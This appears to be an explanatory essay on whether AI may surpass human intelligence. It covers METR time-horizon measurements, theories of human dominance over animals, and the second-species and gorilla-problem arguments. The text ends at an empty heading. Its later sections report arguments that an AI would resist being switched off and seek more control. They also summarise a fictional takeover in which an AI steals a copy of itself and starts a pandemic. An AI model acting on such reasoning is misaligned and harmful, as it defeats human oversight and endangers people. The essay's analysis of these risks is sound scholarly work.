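# If Humans Were No Longer the Most Intelligent Beings on Earth

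## What it means to be the most intelligent, and how close AI is to it

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that clearly outperforms the best humans at almost every kind of intellectual work. No publicly known system fitted that description in December 2026, though AI models had overtaken specialists in parts of mathematics and programming. Throughout recorded history, nothing on Earth has been more intelligent than humans, and ordinary assumptions about power and expertise formed under that condition.

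### What "smarter than us" could mean

People who disagree about whether AI is smarter than humans often mean different things by intelligence. The word most often means skill at hard tasks, and nearly all tests of AI measure this. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, noted that older tests compared specialised programs with ordinary people, while newer ones more often compare general-purpose systems with experts on problems that need both expertise and complex reasoning. In this sense, whether AI is smarter than humans depends on which tasks are compared, so people who choose different tasks can reasonably disagree.

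François Chollet, an AI researcher, rejected that usage in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, after allowing for what the learner already knew and how much practice it had. If two students get the same mark in Spanish after one studied for a month and the other for six years, the first is the quicker learner. A language model trained on more chemistry than any chemist could read in a lifetime might answer more questions than the chemist and still count as the slower learner.

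In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could be excellent at this and have almost any goal. On this definition, "AI is smarter than us" means that, given the same goal and similar resources, an AI would achieve it more often than people would. The outcome of any contest between AI and humans would depend largely on this ability, and exam results are only indirect evidence of it. A chess program rates differently on each definition, because it beats every human player, may need millions of practice games to reach that level, and can't pursue any goal outside chess.

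Researchers also disagree about how to define superintelligence. Hector Zenil, a scientist at King's College London whom the magazine Nautilus interviewed for *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), defines it as a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever can be predicted. Zenil deliberately sets a standard no human could meet, because in Zenil's view most tests, including the ARC picture puzzles that Chollet devised, reward a system for behaving like a person. Newer language models did worse than their predecessors on Zenil's own test, which Zenil takes as a sign that developers tune them to human-centred tests. This is a useful warning about test scores, but a system can be far from flawless and still be well ahead of every human. A definition that compares AI with the best humans is therefore more relevant to whether humans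 lose first place.

To be superintelligent, a system must also be ahead of people in nearly every field. Calculators passed everyone at arithmetic long ago, and nobody thought humanity had been overtaken. A system ahead in most fields would be a much bigger change, but its weak spots could leave people with work, and perhaps leverage, that it could not take over.

A machine could also be smarter than any one person without being smarter than humanity working together. Billions of people pool what they know across many generations, and no individual could build a passenger jet from scratch. A machine better than the best physicist would not yet be better than the physics profession, with its libraries and laboratories. But AI systems also work in groups. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said in an interview for The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control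 of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026) that OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by running 10,000 AI agents together for about four days. Comparing one model with one human expert may therefore underestimate what both AI systems and people can do in groups.

People would also struggle to understand a mind much more capable than their own. If a friend finishes a hard sudoku, you can verify the solution in a minute or two by checking the rows, columns and boxes, without knowing how your friend found it. Following the reasoning is harder, because you have to understand why the 7 had to go in that corner well enough to explain it to someone else and use the same trick on tomorrow's puzzle. You might get lost every time your friend explains it, though with sudoku you can usually follow it eventually if you're patient. The comprehension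 gap is the difference between what a more capable system can work out and what people can follow, even when the work is laid out in front of them.

### Turing, Good and Vinge

In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, suggested that once machines began to think, they would not take long to surpass human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage.

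In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and argued that it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

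The definition is broader than the argument requires, because a machine would only have to surpass people at designing machines to set off the same process. Surpassing them at everything else would not be enough. This is why AI companies' figures on automated AI research now attract attention.

In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage but complained that it did not pursue the most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of Good's kind would not be humankind's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits ..." The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" for the acceleration of ordinary technical progress. Vinge used it for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, when people would have to discard their old models of the world. Science-fiction writers had noticed early that they could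 not see past this point, which they felt as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations led to it soon. Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030.

Vinge also distinguished a mind's speed from its quality. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind running very fast and "strong superhumanity" for a better kind of mind. He doubted that speed could substitute for quality, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. The distinction matters for the comprehension gap because people could in principle follow everything a merely fast mind does, given enough time, but nobody knows whether they could follow a strongly superhuman one.

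### Where AI stood at the end of 2026

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models try the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task in human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it as a logistic curve, which one can write as

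p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because at t = h the chance is exactly one half. It measures how long the work would take a human, and has nothing to do with how long the AI runs. Raising the bar to 80% success shrinks the horizon to h divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1. Much of the argument about these figures comes down to that choice of bar.

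The 2025 paper estimated the horizon of o3, an OpenAI model of that year, at about 110 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's chart had reached 16 hours with Mythos, a 2026 model from Anthropic. METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newer evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and found some abilities still improving exponentially. METR's *How Does Time Horizon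 Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months, not only in software but also in science questions and contest mathematics.

The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which are often based on few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For o3, that would put the 110-minute horizon anywhere from about 48 minutes to a little over four hours.

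A more basic complaint is that the tasks differ from real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin pointed out that a computer can score every task in the original benchmark, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that few involve penalties for mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. METR's own paper had listed these differences. Witkin added that the human times came from a small and biased sample of the researchers' peers.

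METR's 2026 update partly addressed this point by adding tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on them. In one exercise, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. Part of the reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to a question such as which line of research to pursue. Models are getting better at tasks that require judgment, however. METR rated recent models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

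AI shows the same unevenness in daily work at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, AI agents working on their own finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. By type of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the agents still struggle with research judgment and experiment planning, and that work that looks complete can need substantial human correction. People therefore still do a large part of the work of designing better AI, the skill on which Good's argument depends.

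AI systems still have some weaknesses that a sensible ten-year-old mostly avoids. For example, many models make up an answer when asked for a fact they do not know. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, also still finds AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

### Have humans already lost first place?

The economics blogger Noah Smith argued in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (February 2026) that humans either had lost their place as the most intelligent beings or soon would. Smith's evidence is mostly of skill: gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solutions to open mathematical problems, and top marks in graduate classes. Smith accepts that every measure of intelligence is open to dispute and that AI does not think as people do, but considers the second point irrelevant, since a submarine outruns any fish without paddling fins.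 The essay concludes that humans are losing their place "in any meaningful functional sense of the word". It also concedes that AI lacks long-term memory and cannot learn on the fly, and predicts that developers will eventually fix both. Because both are limits on learning, Smith's case was still a forecast under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

Altman went further on 2 November 2026, telling The National that AI "was mostly not as smart as our smartest scientists" at the start of the year, "and now it's mostly smarter than them." In July, Altman had said on a podcast that the world was now "in the singularity", a claim that Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) rejects in its title. Altman has a commercial interest in such claims. Landymore's *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human* (2026) recalls that OpenAI was mocked for advertising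 GPT-5's intelligence as "PhD-level" in 2025, but accepts that this has since come true, in a sense, in mathematics.

Altman's claim is strongest in mathematics. Later in November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge together proved the Riemann hypothesis. But the evidence, including OpenAI's own, doesn't support the claim for scientists' work in general. Scientists also have to choose questions and judge whether results mean anything, and the models score worst on tests of those abilities.

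Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily M. Bender, a linguist, argue in an essay that appeared in Japanese as *「超知能」近づく？* (2026) ("Is 'superintelligence' near?") that talk of superintelligence is company hype, and that AI's mathematical results turned out to be less novel than they looked when experts examined them. They wrote before the Riemann proof, which makes their claim about mathematics much harder to defend. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, makes a narrower case that has held up better. He objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work, and that a chart of software tasks cannot show that a model can do most of what people do in the same number of hours, such as watching an unfamiliar film and discussing its plot sensibly.

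In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports that AI had an 80% success rate on real tasks that take a human about nine minutes at Google and about sixteen at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for the full factor of ten, the benchmark estimates are three or four times too long.

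AI's performance on real work is improving far more slowly than the forecasts implied, as Naam also argues, but quickly by most other standards. Between March and October 2026, the success rate on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, under the messy conditions that Naam thinks benchmarks leave out. Karnofsky observed in January 2025 that nobody could give a stable answer anymore to what people can do that AI cannot, and the answers critics gave in 2026 have also become outdated quickly.

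## Why humans came to dominate other animals

How much it would matter if humans were no longer the most intelligent beings depends on what being the most intelligent did for them. Humans live in almost every habitat on land, and the survival of most other large animals now depends on human decisions. The usual explanation is intelligence, but researchers disagree about which part of it was responsible. Some point to the processing power of a single brain, others to reasoning and planning, and others to the habit of learning from other people and passing on the results. If processing power explains human dominance, an AI would mainly need enough computing hardware to displace humans, but if the explanation is learning from others, even a brilliant AI would achieve little without access to the knowledge humans have accumulated and a way to add to it.

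### Brains and neurons

Brain size alone can't explain why humans came to dominate other animals. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kg, an elephant's is about three times as heavy, and those of several whale species are four to six times as heavy. Human brains are unusually large for our bodies, about seven times what one would expect of a mammal our size, and biologists long cited this to explain the difference. But capuchin monkeys rank above gorillas on that measure, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

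The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2013), writing in the volume *In the Light of Evolution*, argued that the number of neurons matters more. Her laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts samples of it. The counts revealed that different groups of mammals follow different rules. If M is the mass of the brain and N its number of neurons, then roughly

M ∝ N^1.5 in rodents, and M ∝ N in primates.

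A rodent with ten times as many neurons as another has a brain about 35 times heavier, while a primate with ten times as many neurons as another has a brain only ten or eleven times heavier. Primates fit far more neurons into a brain of a given size, and humans have the largest primate brain, with about 86 billion neurons by Herculano-Houzel's count. On this account, the human brain is a scaled-up version of an ordinary primate brain. Goriely (2024) argued in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the true number of neurons could lie anywhere from 61 to 99 billion.

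An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 5.6 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex of one African elephant, compared with 16.3 billion in humans. Pilot whales may have more cortical neurons than humans. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) estimates 37.2 billion from tissue samples of ten pilot whales, almost twice its figure for humans. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025), Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues suspect that such estimates rest on too little tissue. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in a minke whale, a species for which the older method had given 12.8 billion. They counted the neurons in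 half of one brain and doubled the result, so their study doesn't settle the number for pilot whales, but it makes the higher estimate hard to rely on.

Even if humans have the most cortical neurons, neuron count is only loosely related to ability. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) describes the evidence as ambiguous even in primates, the most studied group. People also had brains of about today's size for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and for most of that time they were a fairly rare animal. More neurons may have been necessary for dominance, but something else must explain why it came when it did.

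### Reasoning faster than prey can evolve

In 1987 the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans occupy a "cognitive niche". *The Cognitive Niche* (Pinker, 2010) sets out their argument. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which is harmed by losing it. Over many generations, prey evolve defences such as speed, armour or poison, and predators evolve ways round them. Humans can work out how a defence functions, then devise, test and improve a trap within one lifetime, while the prey can respond only by evolving.

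Pinker gives the example of how the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunt armadillos. They recognise an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance, fan smoke into it, and seal the other exits when smoke comes out of them. Then they listen at the ground and dig where they hear movement. Once, after digging several empty holes, a hunter knotted the end of a vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened for the knot. He then laid the vine along the ground to show them where to dig. A deep burrow with several exits is a good defence against most predators, but armadillos cannot evolve new defences as quickly as people can invent new ways to hunt them.

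Pinker credits cooperation and language as well as causal reasoning, since a hunter who explains the vine trick to others can still use it and can expect something in return. Together, these abilities would explain why large animals seem to have died out in many places soon after people first arrived.

In this account, human hunters had the advantage because they invented new tactics faster than their prey could adapt. This explanation is easy to misapply to AI, because people can adapt much faster than prey can. They can change a password, pass a law or switch off a machine, sometimes on the day they notice a problem. To have the same advantage over people, an AI would have to invent tactics much faster than people and their institutions could invent responses. It would also need some means of carrying out those tactics.

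### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

If humans were better at thinking in general, even small children should beat apes at most mental tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 physical and social tasks. The physical tasks dealt with space, quantities and causes, and included tracking a hidden reward and judging which of two amounts was larger. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

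| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks, but the children did much better on social ones. The gap was largest in copying a solution that an adult had just demonstrated. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning what their group knows, and that the rest of adult human ability develops largely from these skills.

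The averages make the result look cleaner than it is. Children did better than chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, four times the children's age, so toddlers who match them may well be developing faster in physical reasoning too.

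Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object to the whole design. The children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over, and most captive apes have not. Only the apes took the tests in cages. In an earlier study of pointing, the only two apes raised in a human cultural setting did about as well as the children, though two animals are weak evidence. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, and bolder apes did no better on the social tasks. This makes it less likely that the apes were merely shy of the tester, but it doesn't rule out an effect of upbringing.

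The test also does not separate other species as brain size would predict. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like apes. The safest reading is that human toddlers are exceptionally good at learning from people. Researchers still dispute how much of that ability is inherited and how much comes from two years of practice.

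### The explorers who starved

In *The cultural niche*, the anthropologists Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that greater intelligence does not explain why humans can live almost anywhere, though they accept that the average human is smarter than the average chimpanzee. They think nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one difficult habitat. The evidence they find most telling comes from explorers who had to try.

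Sir John Franklin sailed for the Canadian Arctic in 1845 with two ships, a hand-picked crew, an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island. All 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy, in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, but he learned from the Netsilik how to dress in animal skins, catch seals and drive a dog sled. His crew survived and completed the Northwest Passage.

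The Burke and Wills expedition across Australia went much the same way. As Henrich and McElreath recount in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Robert Burke and three companions left their base at Cooper's Creek in 1860 with twelve weeks' food, and were eating their pack animals before the return journey was over. One man died on the way. The others were stranded along the creek, and Henrich (2016) notes in *The Secret of Our Success* that they could neither fish nor hunt. They lived on fish from local people and on nardoo, a plant they had seen the locals eat. Burke and Wills died there, but John King survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in.

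These men had the same kind of brain as their neighbours, so differences in brains can't explain who starved. But Franklin's crew was far larger than a Netsilik hunting group, and even skilled hunters might have struggled to feed 129 people. Two years is also a short time to reinvent a way of life. And Amundsen could learn from the Netsilik, which no chimpanzee could have done, so individual intelligence was still necessary, if only to acquire what other people knew.

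Even with decades to do it, the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland couldn't recreate tools they had lost. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members. For about forty years the survivors lived without kayaks, bows or fish spears, though they remembered that such things existed. Migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools around 1862, and the population, which had been shrinking, began to grow.

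Learning from others does not automatically make a group better off, however. Boyd and colleagues describe a model of why, which one can simplify as follows. Suppose that the right technique for local conditions is worth b and that working it out costs c, so a person who works it out gains b − c. An imitator pays nothing, but gains b only if the copied technique is still right, which has probability a. While imitators are rare they do better, so they multiply. Then more and more of them copy other imitators, their information gets staler, and a falls until

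ab = b − c.

At that point, everyone gains only what they would have gained if nobody had ever imitated. Copying raises the whole group's success only if it also improves what there is to copy. People manage this by copying when a problem is too hard to solve alone, choosing successful people to copy, and keeping small improvements. In 1824 a Greenlandic hunter, Jens Reimer, tried to steady his kayak for shooting by fitting a rudder like those on European ships. It worked badly, but younger hunters copied it. Embarrassed by their clumsy versions, they hid them below the waterline and found that a rudder there steadied the boat. Fifty years of small changes turned it into the modern kayak keel.

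People can also benefit from such practices without understanding why they work. Fijian women avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which protects them from dangerous toxins, but they give different reasons for the taboos. People depended on knowledge that no single person understood long before there were computers.

Of the three explanations, the cultural one best fits the timing of human dominance, because knowledge can accumulate for millennia while brains stay the same. It doesn't replace the other two, since chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate knowledge and have gathered very little. The cultural explanation also suggests that AI could share the human advantage, because much of human knowledge is already in writing and developers train their models on it.

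### Neanderthals and other near equals

Recorded history covers only about 5,000 of the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. For most of the time before that, other human species were also alive, including the Neanderthals of Europe and western Asia, the Denisovans further east, and the small *Homo floresiensis* in Indonesia. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* places their brain-to-body ratio among the highest in the human genus, though they evolved it separately. We can't test Neanderthals' intelligence directly, so it's not certain that our ancestors were always clearly more intelligent.

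The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, thousands of years after modern humans had spread into their territory. Possible causes include competition with modern humans, a changing climate, inbreeding in small and scattered groups, and absorption through interbreeding, which left most people alive today with some Neanderthal DNA. Researchers have not been able to separate these causes, and several may have acted together. The clearest difference between the two groups in the record is their range. Boyd and colleagues note that Neanderthals kept to temperate regions, while modern humans had reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. Modern humans may have spread farther because they had better minds, or because they lived in larger and better-connected groups, where inventions were less likely to be lost when their inventors died.

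Being nearly as intelligent as modern humans did not protect the Neanderthals. If modern humans displaced them by being more intelligent, a fairly small lead was enough. But modern humans may have prevailed because their populations were larger and better connected, which would mean that a species can lose its place to another that is no more intelligent.

### Are firms and states already smarter than people?

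If human ability is largely collective, comparing AI with individual people may be misleading. A February 2026 essay in The Conversation made this case and noted that groups can outperform their best members when they combine different perspectives and coordinate well. It concluded that AI is not about to surpass human intelligence, partly because AI systems work in isolation. That premise is out of date, since OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematical problem.

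Individuals can outperform groups at some tasks. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. But no individual could do the work of a national tax authority or a large hospital. A market price can reflect a drought, a strike and a change in fashion, even if no single trader knows about all three. If intelligence means achieving goals, some of these bodies are already well beyond any person, and people live among them without much alarm. One could take this as evidence that people would cope with superintelligent AI.

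It is weak evidence, because companies and states consist of people. Employees have to understand and carry out a company's plans, and any of them can object, resign or call a journalist. Companies also deliberate at human speed, so a regulator who takes an extra year to respond may still act in time. Their records are in human language, and somebody understands each part of a product as complex as an airliner, even though nobody understands all of it. Companies and states also need living people as staff, customers or taxpayers, which gives them some reason to keep people well.

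Even with those advantages, people have had mixed success in controlling large organisations. The East India Company, a trading firm, came to rule much of India. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many bank directors did not understand the securities their banks held. Investigators could still work out afterwards what had happened, because people had made every decision and could explain most of them. A firm staffed mainly by AI agents would have the abilities of a large organisation without much of what lets outsiders restrain one.

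### Copying, speed, numbers and memory

Humans pass on skills slowly. Among hunter-gatherers, according to figures Pinker cites, men eat more food than they bring home until they are 18 and don't bring home the most until they are 32. A developer can copy a trained AI model as quickly as any other file, and the copy immediately has all the original's skills. The number of copies that can run depends on how many chips are available. AI models also read and write much faster than people, though using them doesn't shorten the time a crop trial or a drug test takes.

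Numbers help less when every member of a group has the same gaps in knowledge. Franklin had 129 men, but none of them could hunt seals through the ice. Copies of one model similarly share its blind spots, and they inherit the gaps in what people have written down. According to the essay in The Conversation, about 80% of online content is in ten languages, out of more than 7,000. A great deal of practical skill isn't written down at all, and Franklin's crew died despite having a library.

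Shared memory is the ingredient that AI systems have least reliably. All copies of a model start with what it learned in training, but what one copy works out on a task does not automatically reach the others. Agents can leave notes for each other, and developers can train the next model on what the last one produced. Whether knowledge then accumulates depends on whether learners copy what works and drop what doesn't, as in Boyd and colleagues' model. The Conversation's essay warns that models trained on AI output will amplify one another's errors, which is a danger where nobody can tell good output from bad. Computers can often check results in mathematics and programming, so AI systems could accumulate reliable knowledge there much sooner than in fields where the only test is long experience.

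## Whether greater intelligence brings power over those with less

Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on what people do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the *gorilla problem* after them in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes him describing it as the problem of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Nick Bostrom raised a similar worry in 2015 when he asked why chimpanzees had never flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that people anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system would be much better at this than people are.

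### The argument step by step

Richard Ngo argued in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) that people control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better than people at such things and don't want to obey them, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo called this the second-species argument and broke it into four steps. Some steps support the claim that more intelligent AIs could gain power over people, while the others support a separate claim that AIs would use this power against people's interests.

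| Step in Ngo's argument | What it is about | What the gorilla comparison adds |
|---|---|---|
| People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans | Ability | Nothing |
| Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals | Motive | Nothing |
| Their goals will conflict with what people want | Motive | An example of a dominant species doing harm without malice |
| They would gain control of humanity's future | Ability | One precedent |

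All four steps have to hold. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Ngo was most confident that people will build such AIs, next most confident that AIs with conflicting goals would gain control, and least confident that AIs would pursue large-scale goals at all. So he found the case for ability stronger than the case for motive, a difference that is easy to miss when imagining oneself as the gorilla.

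In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduced the argument to one premise and a reaction: advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that's scary. Carlsmith called this "very far from airtight logic", noting for example that people get to build the "aliens". He doesn't mention that this short version also assumes, rather than shows, that intelligence would bring power, since its premise already describes the AIs as more powerful.

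Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more confident. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their reasons. On motive, they argue that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what its goals are. Humans evolved under selection for survival and reproduction, yet they crave ice cream. Training an AI to be helpful could likewise leave it with goals that nobody intended.

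They compare humanity up against a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military." They expect a superintelligence to find strategies in areas of science that people don't yet understand, think perhaps thousands of times faster than people, and copy itself in minutes.

A cavalry force from two centuries ago would certainly lose to a modern army, but because of the weapons and factories accumulated since then, not because modern soldiers are cleverer. Ngo offers a comparison that counts against the idea that ability brings power. He argues that one modern human, dropped into the Stone Age with only modern knowledge, could probably not take over the world, and this person would have to make all their equipment from scratch. A new superintelligence would own no equipment either, but it would start in a world full of laboratories, factories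 and computers. The case that its ability would bring it power therefore depends largely on how quickly it could start using them and whether people would let it.

### Having power and using it

More than 1,000 mountain gorillas are alive today, up from roughly 600 in the late 1980s, because people decided to protect them. Humans had just as much power over gorillas while the population was falling, but they wanted different things then.

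Steven Pinker thinks human reasoning defeated the defences of prey, but he rejects stories of AI takeover. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), quotes Pinker's complaint that these stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." The two views are consistent, because intelligence could bring power without bringing a wish for it.

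Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured them, and AI never went through natural selection. Intelligence helps an agent reach a goal but doesn't supply the goal. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in close groups with no clear dominance hierarchy.

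Russell replies that even without such an instinct, an AI would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve any objective if it is switched off first. Fortune (2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, expects any smart AI to very quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists such subgoals as a separate danger, because they could arise even if developers specified an AI's objective correctly.

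The reply works much better for large-scale goals than for small ones. An AI trying to prove as many theorems as possible could always use another power station, but an AI trying to book a flight by noon gains nothing from one, and seizing one would probably make it miss the deadline. Russell's argument therefore depends on AIs having large-scale goals, which is the step Ngo trusted least. It also assumes that the AI will use any means to reach its goal, but developers can try to train it to avoid some of them.

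Even opposed goals need not lead to a fight. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a bargaining model of war to the question. In the simplest version of such a model, an AI and humanity dispute something worth 1. The AI would win a fight with probability p, and fighting would cost the AI a and humanity h. The AI can then expect p − a from fighting, and humanity can expect 1 − p − h. Both sides would do better with any deal that gives the AI a share s such that

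p − a < s < p + h.

Since both sides lose something by fighting, such a deal always exists, and a war needs further explanation. Goldstein thinks two of the standard explanations are especially likely here. The sides may disagree about p, because AI abilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. For instance, an AI that is still improving would have less reason each year to respect terms it accepted when it was weaker.

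Peace on these terms could still be bad for people. If p is 0.95 and fighting would cost the AI 0.03, the AI would prefer fighting to any deal that leaves humanity more than 8%. With a big enough gap in power, people could lose most of what they have without a fight.

### Which abilities bring power

Comparisons with gorillas also tend to skip over what "more intelligent" means. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the gorilla illustrates helplessness without establishing which abilities would make people similarly helpless. The version that irritates Brock goes from "better at a task" to "generally smarter" and then to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing", with no argument for either step.

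Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, went further and called "smarter than humans" meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, then, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, which Russell calls "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees. This answers Kelly well, because it shows that a species can dominate another without being ahead on every dimension, but it doesn't help with Brock's question, which is about the dimensions that matter.

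Other animals offer little guidance on whether greater intelligence brings power. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it's not clear that they have dominated moths in any sense. Humans are the only species whose intelligence brought it power on a global scale, so any view about which ability was responsible rests on a single case.

Ngo suggests two candidates, coordinating on a large scale and inventing new technology. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives a longer list, taken from Bostrom, that includes hacking, manipulating people, making money and designing better AI. Researchers can test for these abilities one at a time, which brings them closer to what Brock asks for than "much smarter" is.

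Neither list includes pure mathematics. In Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story, an AI named Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time it finishes training, but that ability alone gives it no power over anyone. Sable gains power by stealing a copy of itself, getting access to biology laboratories and starting a pandemic.

### Why the cleverest people don't rule

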